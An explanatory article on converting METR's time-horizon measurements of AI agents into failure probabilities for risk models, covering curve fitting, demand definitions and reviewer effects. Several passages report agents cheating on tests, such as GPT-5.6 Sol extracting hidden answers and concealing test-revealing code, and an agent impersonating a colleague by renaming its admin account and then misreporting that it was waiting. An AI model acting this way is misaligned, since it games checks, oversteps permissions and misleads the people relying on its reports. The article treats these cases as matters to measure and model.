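# Turning AI agents' time horizons into failure probabilities for risk models

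## What a risk model needs and what a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. The time horizon is a widely used measure of what agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours.

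A risk model describes in numbers how an activity can lead to harm. Someone building one for a deployed agent knows roughly how long the agent's tasks are and needs to know how often it fails at them. A time horizon does not give that failure rate directly, because it is the task length at which the agent succeeds at a fixed rate.

A curve that gives the agent's success rate at every task length connects its time horizon to the failure probability a risk model needs. METR fits such a curve for each agent and reports two points on it, the 50% and 80% horizons. Getting from those points to a failure probability for a particular workplace takes several steps. Most of them have a published basis in METR's work or in reliability engineering, but there seems to be no published standard for the whole procedure.

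### Risk as frequency, probability and harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of three terms: the frequency of the event that starts a sequence, the probability that the rest of the sequence follows, and the size of the resulting harm. Other high-risk industries have long used this approach. Murray and colleagues give the example of the American aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 aircraft-years. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself.

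An event tree lays out such a sequence as a diagram. It begins with one starting event and divides wherever things can go more than one way, with a probability on each branch. Suppose that a software company passes 1,000 maintenance tickets a year to an agent, and that a human reviewer looks over each change before it goes live. With invented numbers, and with p for the unknown chance that the agent fails, the tree looks like this:

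```
Agent receives a ticket (1,000 a year)
├── agent succeeds (1 − p) ............ no harm
└── agent fails (p)
    ├── reviewer catches it (0.9) ..... someone redoes the work
    └── reviewer misses it (0.1) ...... faulty change goes live, $5,000
```

The expected yearly loss is the product of the values along the lowest path: 1,000 × p × 0.1 × $5,000, or $500,000 × p. If the agent fails on 10% of tickets, the company should expect to lose $50,000 a year, and at 20%, $100,000. The 0.1 is the conditional probability that the reviewer misses a fault the agent has made. The company can count its tickets, put a price on an outage and test its reviewers by slipping known faults into the queue. Until the deployment has a track record, though, the company has to get p from another source, and any percentage error in p produces the same percentage error in the expected loss.

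Murray and colleagues have mostly applied their method to a different kind of tree. In their models of cyber attacks, an AI system helps the attacker, so harm lies on the branch where the attack *succeeds*. They ask experts to translate benchmark scores into the probabilities along that branch. When people depend on the agent's work, harm comes from failure instead. The same success curve could in principle inform both kinds of model, but a more capable agent raises the risk in the attack model and lowers it in the maintenance model.

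Safety engineers have established names for quantities like p. For equipment that stands idle until someone needs it, they use probability of failure on demand, which is 0.002 for a standby generator that fails to start on 2 out of 1,000 calls. For people, they use human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. Human reliability analysis estimates such probabilities for control-room operators and others in safety-critical work. Analysts typically start with a base rate for the type of action, then adjust it for context, including training, stress, the quality of the written procedures and the time available.

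The agent's counterpart is a *per-demand failure probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn demand in a stated deployment ends in failure. A demand is one occasion on which someone gives the agent a task and relies on the result. The probability is a rate per call, like the generator's figure, but it depends heavily on the task and the working conditions, as the human figure does.

The human time of a task on METR's scale differs from the time available in human reliability analysis, which is how long an operator has before it is too late to act. More available time makes an operator's error less likely, whereas a longer human time indicates a harder task, which an agent is more likely to fail. An analyst who entered a four-hour task as "four hours available" would therefore lower the failure probability instead of raising it. Human time also differs from the agent's own running time.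 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a deployment imposes a deadline or a cap on computing, the modeller has to account for that separately.

### How METR builds a horizon

The measurement starts with a suite of tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original suite had 170 tasks: 66 single-step actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one of the easiest tasks, the agent has to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a tool for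 testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. METR has since expanded the suite into a version called Time Horizon 1.1. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt it. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

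These people know their field but have not seen the project before, so they take longer than someone who already works on it. When contractors worked on issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At those ratios, a four-hour task on METR's scale could take the person who normally does it 13 to 48 minutes.

METR's analysis also treats the human times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran it without that assumption and found that the doubling rate of the horizons hardly changed. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. These results are more reassuring for forecasters interested in the trend than for risk modellers, who need the level.

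The agent then attempts every task six times (about eight in the original study), within a limit on tokens and time, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a passing mark that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, and change the score where necessary.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails, with the logarithm of human time as the predictor. Kwa and colleagues write the success probability as σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With natural logarithms this simplifies to

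S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the ratio t/h is 1 when raised to any power, so the chance of success, S(t), is one half for any slope. The chance of failure at length t is 1 − S(t).

For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or just under twelve hours. Its predicted success rate therefore falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become roughly ten times longer. The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint on a logarithmic time scale, so another factor of ten brings success down to 20%, at about 123 hours, or three working weeks. The longest task in the original suite took people 30 hours, so the 20% point depends almost entirely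 on the shape of the formula.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks as well as attempts. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the remaining tasks. Tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, and the curve averages over those differences.

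The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to linear elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

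### The latest published horizons

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

That last number is uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take it literally and gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR also needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Choices in the analysis matter more as the suite runs out of hard tasks. METR (2026) explained in a note that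 March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A 50% horizon above that limit shows that an agent is very capable on these tasks, but it is a poor value for h in the formula.

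Later evaluations had further problems. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and found that the result depended heavily on whether runs in which the model cheated counted as passes. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment, or used methods the task ruled out, more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its standard agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A risk modeller would also have to ask what the same behaviour would do in a live system. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their bearing on AI research.

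*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's newest capability update, published on 20 November. METR's new time horizon plot includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour warning predates this change. Anyone estimating a failure probability for a current model should take both the horizon and its limits from the November release, and should not combine horizons from the old and new suites.

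### The steps of the conversion

The order of work is as follows.

1. Decide what counts as one demand in the deployment, and what counts as a failure.
2. Rebuild the success curve S(t) from the 50% and 80% horizons.
3. Average the failure probability, 1 − S(t), over the lengths of the tasks that people will actually give the agent.
4. Examine the short tasks separately, because failures there are rare and the benchmark measures them poorly.
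5. Correct for differences between the benchmark and the deployment.
6. Enter the result on the agent's branch of the event tree, as a range.
7. Attach a severity, meaning the size of the harm, to each kind of failure.

A single example can illustrate all seven. The agent is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Newer models exist, but at least its 50% horizon is below METR's 16-hour limit. In the invented deployment, 60% of demands are tasks that take a human five minutes, 30% take thirty minutes and 10% take four hours. The average demand therefore takes a human 36 minutes, and the four-hour tasks make up two thirds of the total human time.

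All three lengths are well within the range METR has tested, so the example doesn't require extrapolating to week-long projects. It is weaker for short tasks, because nine in ten demands fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty almost stops changing with task length. The logistic formula may therefore overstate the difference between the agent's results on five-minute and thirty-minute tasks.

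## Deciding what counts as a demand and as a failure

In the maintenance example, the probability p is the share of demands that end in failure, so the company has to define "demand" and "failure" before calculating anything. Changing a definition can alter p more than any refinement of the mathematics. Counting the same agent's work by the day instead of by the ticket can more than triple p. The definition of failure can matter even more. When METR (2026) asked whether maintainers would accept an agent's code, instead of whether the code passed automatic tests, the 50% horizon of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from about 50 minutes to about 8.

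### One task or many

METR defines a task as a self-contained piece of work that nobody could easily split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

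Suppose the company gives Claude Opus 4.6 ten unrelated tickets that would each take a human 70 minutes. The agent's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so it should fail on about two of them. If failures on different tickets are independent, the chance that it fails on at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Treating the tickets as a single 700-minute job would understate that chance. Because 700 minutes is close to the agent's 50% horizon of 719 minutes, the estimate would be about 50%.

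An issue can also contain more than one task. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a handful of issues from METR's own code, one of which described two unrelated tasks. Maintainers needed 5 minutes for one and 235 minutes for the other. In five attempts at each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always got full marks on the short task and zero on the long one. Its failure rate in these attempts is 100% if the issue counts as one demand and 50% if it counts as two.

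The maintenance company has 1,000 tickets a year, or four on each of 250 working days. Suppose again that the agent fails on 10% of tickets, independently. The chance of at least one failed ticket in a day is then 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. The table uses the values from the event tree: a 10% chance that the reviewer misses a fault and a $5,000 loss when that happens.

| What the company counts | Demands a year | Failure probability | Expected yearly loss |
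|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 1,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Working days | 250 | 34% | $43,000 |
| Tickets, with the daily probability by mistake | 1,000 | 34% | $172,000 |
| Working days, with the per-ticket probability by mistake | 250 | 10% | $12,500 |

The daily count gives a slightly lower loss than the ticket count because a day with two failed tickets counts only once. An average bad day has 1.16 failed tickets, so raising the loss per bad day by 16% brings the total back to $50,000. Mixing the two units causes a much larger error, and is easy to do when one person estimates the probability and another supplies the number of demands.

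Tickets are the natural unit if each change goes live separately. If the company instead combines each day's changes into one nightly release, and withdraws the whole release when any part is faulty, the working day is the better unit, because people are relying on the release. If the tickets also build on each other, a day's work starts to resemble one long task, and multiplying the success rates of separate tickets is no longer justified.

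### Retries and human help

METR counts each of an agent's runs separately, so the horizon describes a single attempt. A company might let the agent try again after a failure, or have it produce several solutions and keep the best. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping the best of several solutions can improve results substantially on some of their tasks.

If the agent can retry a ticket, the company can count each attempt as a demand, or count the whole ticket as one demand and record a failure only if the final attempt is wrong. This choice can change p substantially. If 10% of first attempts fail and the agent gets one retry after each failure, the failure probability per ticket could be as low as 1% if attempts are independent, or still 10% if the agent always fails the retry. These figures assume that the company notices every failed first attempt. If it notices only half of them, the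 failure probability per ticket is 5.5% even when attempts are independent.

A failed attempt can also have lasting effects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), explains why retrying is riskier for agents than for conventional software. Ordinary programs can label a request so that the receiving system ignores a duplicate. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so the second version may differ from the first and not be recognized as a duplicate. Agents restored to an earlier checkpoint can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. If this can happen in the deployment, a ticket that succeeds on the second attempt may still have done harm on the first, so the company should record each attempt separately.

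Human help raises a similar problem. METR's agents work alone until they submit an answer, whereas a company's developer might notice an agent going wrong and correct it midway. The company could count this as a joint success or as an agent failure that the developer corrected. The second definition fits a benchmark-based estimate better, because nobody helped the agent in the benchmark. The company would then give the developer's help its own branch in the event tree, as it does for the reviewer's.

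The company must count the reviewer's help only once. Suppose it records trouble with 1% of tickets after they go live. That 1% already reflects the reviewer's work, since the agent failed on 10% of tickets and the reviewer caught nine in ten of those failures. An analyst who entered 1% as p and then multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate of 0.1 would get an expected loss of $5,000 a year, when the true figure is $50,000.

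### Whose time the length refers to

Each demand also needs a length, measured as METR does, by the time a skilled newcomer to the project would take. A company's logs usually show how long its regular developers take, which can be much shorter. One error in a plotting script took a METR maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The curve through Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons gives a failure probability of about 5% for a five-minute task and 21% for an 81-minute task. Using the maintainer's time would therefore understate p by a factor of about four.

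Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted agents' performance on these issues better than the maintainers' times did. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and no agent completed it in 30 runs. The evidence covers only a handful of issues and three older models, but it is consistent with how METR defines its scale.

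Estimates can be too short as well. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

The five-minute, thirty-minute and four-hour tasks in the running example are already measured by how long a newcomer would take. A company that took such figures from its own developers' timesheets would have to lengthen them first. It should not take task lengths from the agent's logs either. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may reflect those failures rather than a long task.

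### From a score to a pass or a fail

METR bases its pass marks for scored tasks on human performance. For tasks in the HCAST collection, the pass mark is the target score that human testers also had to reach. For the machine learning research problems, it is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. Some of those people must have scored below that average, and an agent that "fails" such a problem may have done only slightly worse than a typical expert does in a day.

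Using pass marks affects the horizon. When Kwa and colleagues used the scores directly instead, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, compared with about one hour by the usual method. They think the higher figure overstates what recent models can do, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match a human half the time.

An average score can also hide the failure rate. When METR's maintainers graded solutions to the issues from their own code, they gave 1 to a solution they could merge (add to the main code) as is, 0.75 to one that had blemishes but was still mergeable, 0.25 to one that needed small changes first, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts at the plotting-script error. Three perfect solutions and three with blemishes would give that average, with a failure probability of zero. So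 would five perfect solutions and one that needed small changes before merging, but the failure probability would then be one in six.

For a risk model, the pass mark should be the lowest quality of work that the company can rely on. If METR's mark is far from that, the published horizon measures success by a different standard, and the company will need to grade some runs itself. Where partial progress has value, a graded measure may be more useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. It suits work such as making a program faster, but it does not provide a failure probability.

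### What automatic tests miss

METR has run two studies of the gap between passing a test and doing usable work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the maintainers 20 minutes to four hours. Without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, the agent passed them 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

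Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that repairing the test-passing solutions would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. In its LessWrong post on the study, METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously, given the small sample. Both projects also have unusually strict standards.

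The second study, which METR published in March 2026, was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues without being told who or what had written each one. The AI solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

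After this adjustment, the agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The tests seem to reject valid solutions only rarely. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found one where this had happened.

Whether to use the adjustment depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many solutions its reviewers will send back needs the unadjusted rate, which includes the reviewers' inconsistency. A company deciding whether to replace human developers with an agent should judge both by the same standard, so the adjusted rate is more informative.

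Neither rate is the probability of an outage. The maintainers rejected some solutions because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Clumsy code wastes the company's time, and perhaps more of it in later years, but it rarely causes an outage. In a model of outages, p should include the functional faults and leave out most of the style complaints, while a model of maintenance costs should include both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50-minute horizon therefore makes p too low for either model, and its 8-minute horizon probably makes p too high for the outage model.

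There are other reasons not to use the 8-minute figure directly. SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, which makes horizons calculated from it unstable. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a solution after review. METR also thinks that better prompting could remove many of the problems, and newer models may do better. Still, the study shows that a horizon based on automatic tests describes how often the agent passes such tests, and that reviewers can apply a much stricter standard.

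### Stopping, crashing and doing damage

Some deployments need more categories than pass and fail. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely, for example by handing the problem to a person. An agent that recognises it is stuck and asks for help has failed the benchmark task, but in the maintenance example it has cost the company very little.

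One run they discuss went quite differently. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A benchmark would record one failed task, but the company would also have a corrupted user directory. To judge how bad each failure is, the company needs to distinguish this kind from a polite request for help.

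The company must also decide whether "the agent" includes the software and services around the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. METR restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks and adjusts the setup beforehand to remove spurious failures, so its success rates probably include few crashes of this kind. For people who rely on the answer, a crash is a failed demand even if the model didn't cause it, so the company has to add the probability of a crash separately.

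### Runs in which the agent cheats

How evaluators score cheating can change a horizon more than any other choice discussed here. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from the same runs. The last column below gives the failure probability that each result implies for a four-hour task, assuming Sol's success curve has the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6's.

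| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Failure on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 35% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 15% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | under 8% |

METR does not regard any of the three horizons as robust, so the last column shows only how much the rule matters. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

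METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits the maintenance company, which wants working software, not changes that merely pass the tests. Such changes are also harder to catch than ordinary mistakes because they look like successes. The reviewer who misses 10% of ordinary mistakes may miss a much larger share of these changes, so the event tree should give cheating its own branch.

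Counting cheating as success makes more sense in a model of cyber attacks, where the harm comes from the agent succeeding and an attacker has no reason to respect the rules. Even there, the analyst should count only shortcuts that would work against a real target. Breaking out of a restricted environment might work, but finding the expected answer in a test's source code would not, because a real target has no answer file.

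Discarding the runs is harder to justify. It would show how well the agent works when it cannot cheat, but only if the discarded tasks resembled the rest. In Sol's case they did not, because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. An analyst who expects the deployment to block such shortcuts would do better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again. The reruns should use the deployment's instructions, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

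### What an assessor should find written down

Anyone checking a failure probability should be able to find these definitions in writing, ideally dated before the calculation. The entries in brackets are the choices for the running example.

- What one demand is, and how many there are in a year (one ticket; 1,000).
- Whose working time sets the length of a task (a skilled person new to the project).
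- How many attempts the agent gets, and whether anyone may help before it submits its work (one attempt, no help; the reviewer has a separate branch).
- What counts as a pass, and who or what decides (METR's automatic tests and pass marks, until the company has graded some of its own tickets).
- How the estimate treats cheating, crashes and requests for help (cheating counts as failure; the other two need figures from the company's own records).

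## Rebuilding the success curve from the 50% and 80% horizons

The logistic curve has two parameters, h and β, so the 50% and 80% horizons determine the curve and give a failure probability for every task length. The algebra is short, but deciding how far to trust the result takes longer because both horizons come from the same fit, and a change in METR's analysis can raise one while lowering the other.

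### Solving for the slope

Write h50 for the 50% horizon and h80 for the 80% horizon. The curve is simplest in terms of the odds of failure, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of success:

(1 − S(t)) / S(t) = (t/h50)^β

At the 80% horizon the odds of failure are 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so (h80/h50)^β = 1/4. Taking logarithms and solving for the slope gives

β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80)

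For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% horizon (719/70), so β is 1.386/2.329, or about 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve from METR's public records of individual runs. He processed the data somewhat differently from METR and got a 50% horizon of 664 minutes with a slope of 0.61, so rebuilding the curve from the two published horizons loses little accuracy.

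Slopes from other papers may be in different units. Zhao writes METR's fit with base-2 logarithms, so the fitted coefficient is β multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69β. On that scale, Opus 4.6 has a slope of 0.41. An analyst who put 0.41 into the formula above without converting it would get a failure probability of 11% for a five-minute task instead of 5%.

To find the task length for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

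t = h50 · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6 this gives the following horizons.

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 719 minutes |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 98% | 1 minute |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

The last four rows are calculated from the formula. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because its suite has too few tasks to measure one. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that some work, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to detect, is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. On this curve, Opus 4.6 reaches 98% only on tasks of about a minute, despite its twelve-hour horizon.

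For the running example, the curve gives a failure probability of 5% on the five-minute tasks, 13% on the thirty-minute tasks and 34% on the four-hour tasks.

### What a single horizon leaves open

Among the ten most capable models in the current data, Zhao's fitted slopes range from 0.61 for Opus 4.6, the shallowest, to 1.01 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An agent with the same twelve-hour 50% horizon as Opus 4.6 but a slope of 1 would fail on 0.7% of five-minute tasks, where Opus 4.6 fails on 5%. On four-hour tasks the relative gap would be much smaller, 25% against 34%. Someone who knew only the 50% horizon could therefore misjudge the failure rate on five-minute tasks by a factor of seven.

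An 80% horizon alone leaves less uncertainty about short tasks than a 50% horizon alone. If both agents instead had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, with slopes of 0.6 and 1, their failure probabilities on five-minute tasks would be 5% and 1.8%. The slope matters more the further a task is from the known horizon, and five minutes is a factor of 14 away from 70 minutes but a factor of 144 away from 719.

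METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Kwa warned that the logistic curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a new version of an agent improves on very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower and the 80% horizon can fall. A risk modeller would then assign a higher failure rate to short tasks, even though the agent's performance on them had not changed.

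Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" that METR added mainly as a check. He would prefer a flexible curve that can bend in more than one place, and recommended it to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants to measure higher success rates. METR kept the logistic curve partly because it is easy to understand and partly because the suite could support only a couple more parameters. Computing time also mattered, since reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

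### Choosing which horizon to rely on

The 50% horizon is generally better measured than the 80% horizon. Agents pass some tasks near that length and fail others, so the results contain plenty of information about where the curve lies. The 50% horizon also depends less on the choice of formula. When METR tried other reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

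Few companies would use an agent that fails half the time, though. In the running example, the thirty-minute and four-hour tasks lie on either side of the 80% horizon, each within a factor of four of it. The 50% horizon, at 719 minutes, is about three times as long as the longest task. A curve anchored there has to extend far below the 50% horizon to reach most of the demands, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with that distance.

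Even the 50% horizon depends on how the curve is fitted. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives an example from the original suite, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the fitted curve. That range contained just six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. For a company with 90-minute maintenance tasks, the raw success rate at that length would have been a better guide than the horizon.

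METR (2026) reported that the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. That is still few for an agent with a twelve-hour horizon, so the usual advantage of the 50% horizon is weakest for the most capable agents.

### How METR's own choices change the two horizons

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a study by the statistician Alex Barry. It first describes a mistake that METR had corrected on 3 March. The fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and lowered the 80% horizon for nearly all models. Removing the penalty changed the 80% horizons of earlier models even more than the 50% horizons of recent ones.

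The correction matters for anyone who copies horizons from older articles, because the slope formula uses the ratio of the two horizons and both have to come from the same fit. Pairing a 50% horizon from February 2026 with an 80% horizon from April would give a slope that matches neither version of the analysis.

#### The effect of failing easy tasks

In METR's next test, Barry changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in the data for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical agent is at least as good as the real one on every task. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

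METR chooses the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. This is the curve with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for each result is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.7 to the total if the predicted success rate was 50%, and 6.9 if it was 99.9%. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it a poor fit. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which predicts lower success rates on medium-length tasks and higher ones on the longest tasks.

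Results on long tasks would ordinarily keep the far end of the curve from rising. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little such data for an agent with a twelve-hour horizon. Barry found that the change to the easy tasks substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, which was then closest to the suite's limit.

A risk model will overstate failure on moderately short tasks if its 80% horizon is too short, and understate failure on tasks of many hours if its 50% horizon is too long. A modeller should not correct a short 80% horizon by deleting the failures on easy tasks, because those failures are real and would occur often in a maintenance queue full of five-minute tickets.

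#### Other curves

METR also tried about a dozen alternatives to the logistic curve. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, some use a different formula such as the Weibull survival curve, and others follow local averages of the data without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of them therefore make the curve steeper between these two points.

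METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting a model's curve to the rest, and scoring its predictions on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models, so that only the horizon differs between them, had the lowest error on both measures. Several others came close, including the original logistic curve. METR interpreted the result to mean that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

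Fithian repeated the comparison with a larger set of scores. The common slope beat individual slopes on 11 of the 12 scores, including all three that directly test the accuracy of horizons near 80%. It did worse on the other, a score for horizons near 50%. Both analyses indicate that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise, but they are not independent evidence because they use essentially the same tasks.

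Fithian's flexible curves improved the predictions further. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty hardly changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. For the strongest systems, the flexible curves and the common-slope logistic curve nearly coincided, so this flat range is less of a concern for an agent like Opus 4.6 than for GPT-4.

#### The common slope in the running example

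METR reports numerical values for Opus 4.6's common-slope horizons only after correcting for noise in the human times, but it also reports the percentage by which the correction changed them. Undoing the correction gives horizons of about 500 minutes at 50% and 96 minutes at 80%. The slope formula then gives a β of 0.84.

The same method recovers the horizons on private tasks alone. About 15% of the suite is public, and Opus 4.6 did much better on some of those tasks than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. On four machine learning research problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, a large change from so few tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the improvement looked legitimate.

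The last three columns of the table show the failure probability for each task length in the running example.

| Tasks and slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, own slope | 719 min | 70 min | 0.60 | 5% | 13% | 34% |
| All tasks, common slope | 500 min | 96 min | 0.84 | 2% | 9% | 35% |
| Private tasks, own slope | 431 min | 51 min | 0.65 | 5% | 15% | 41% |
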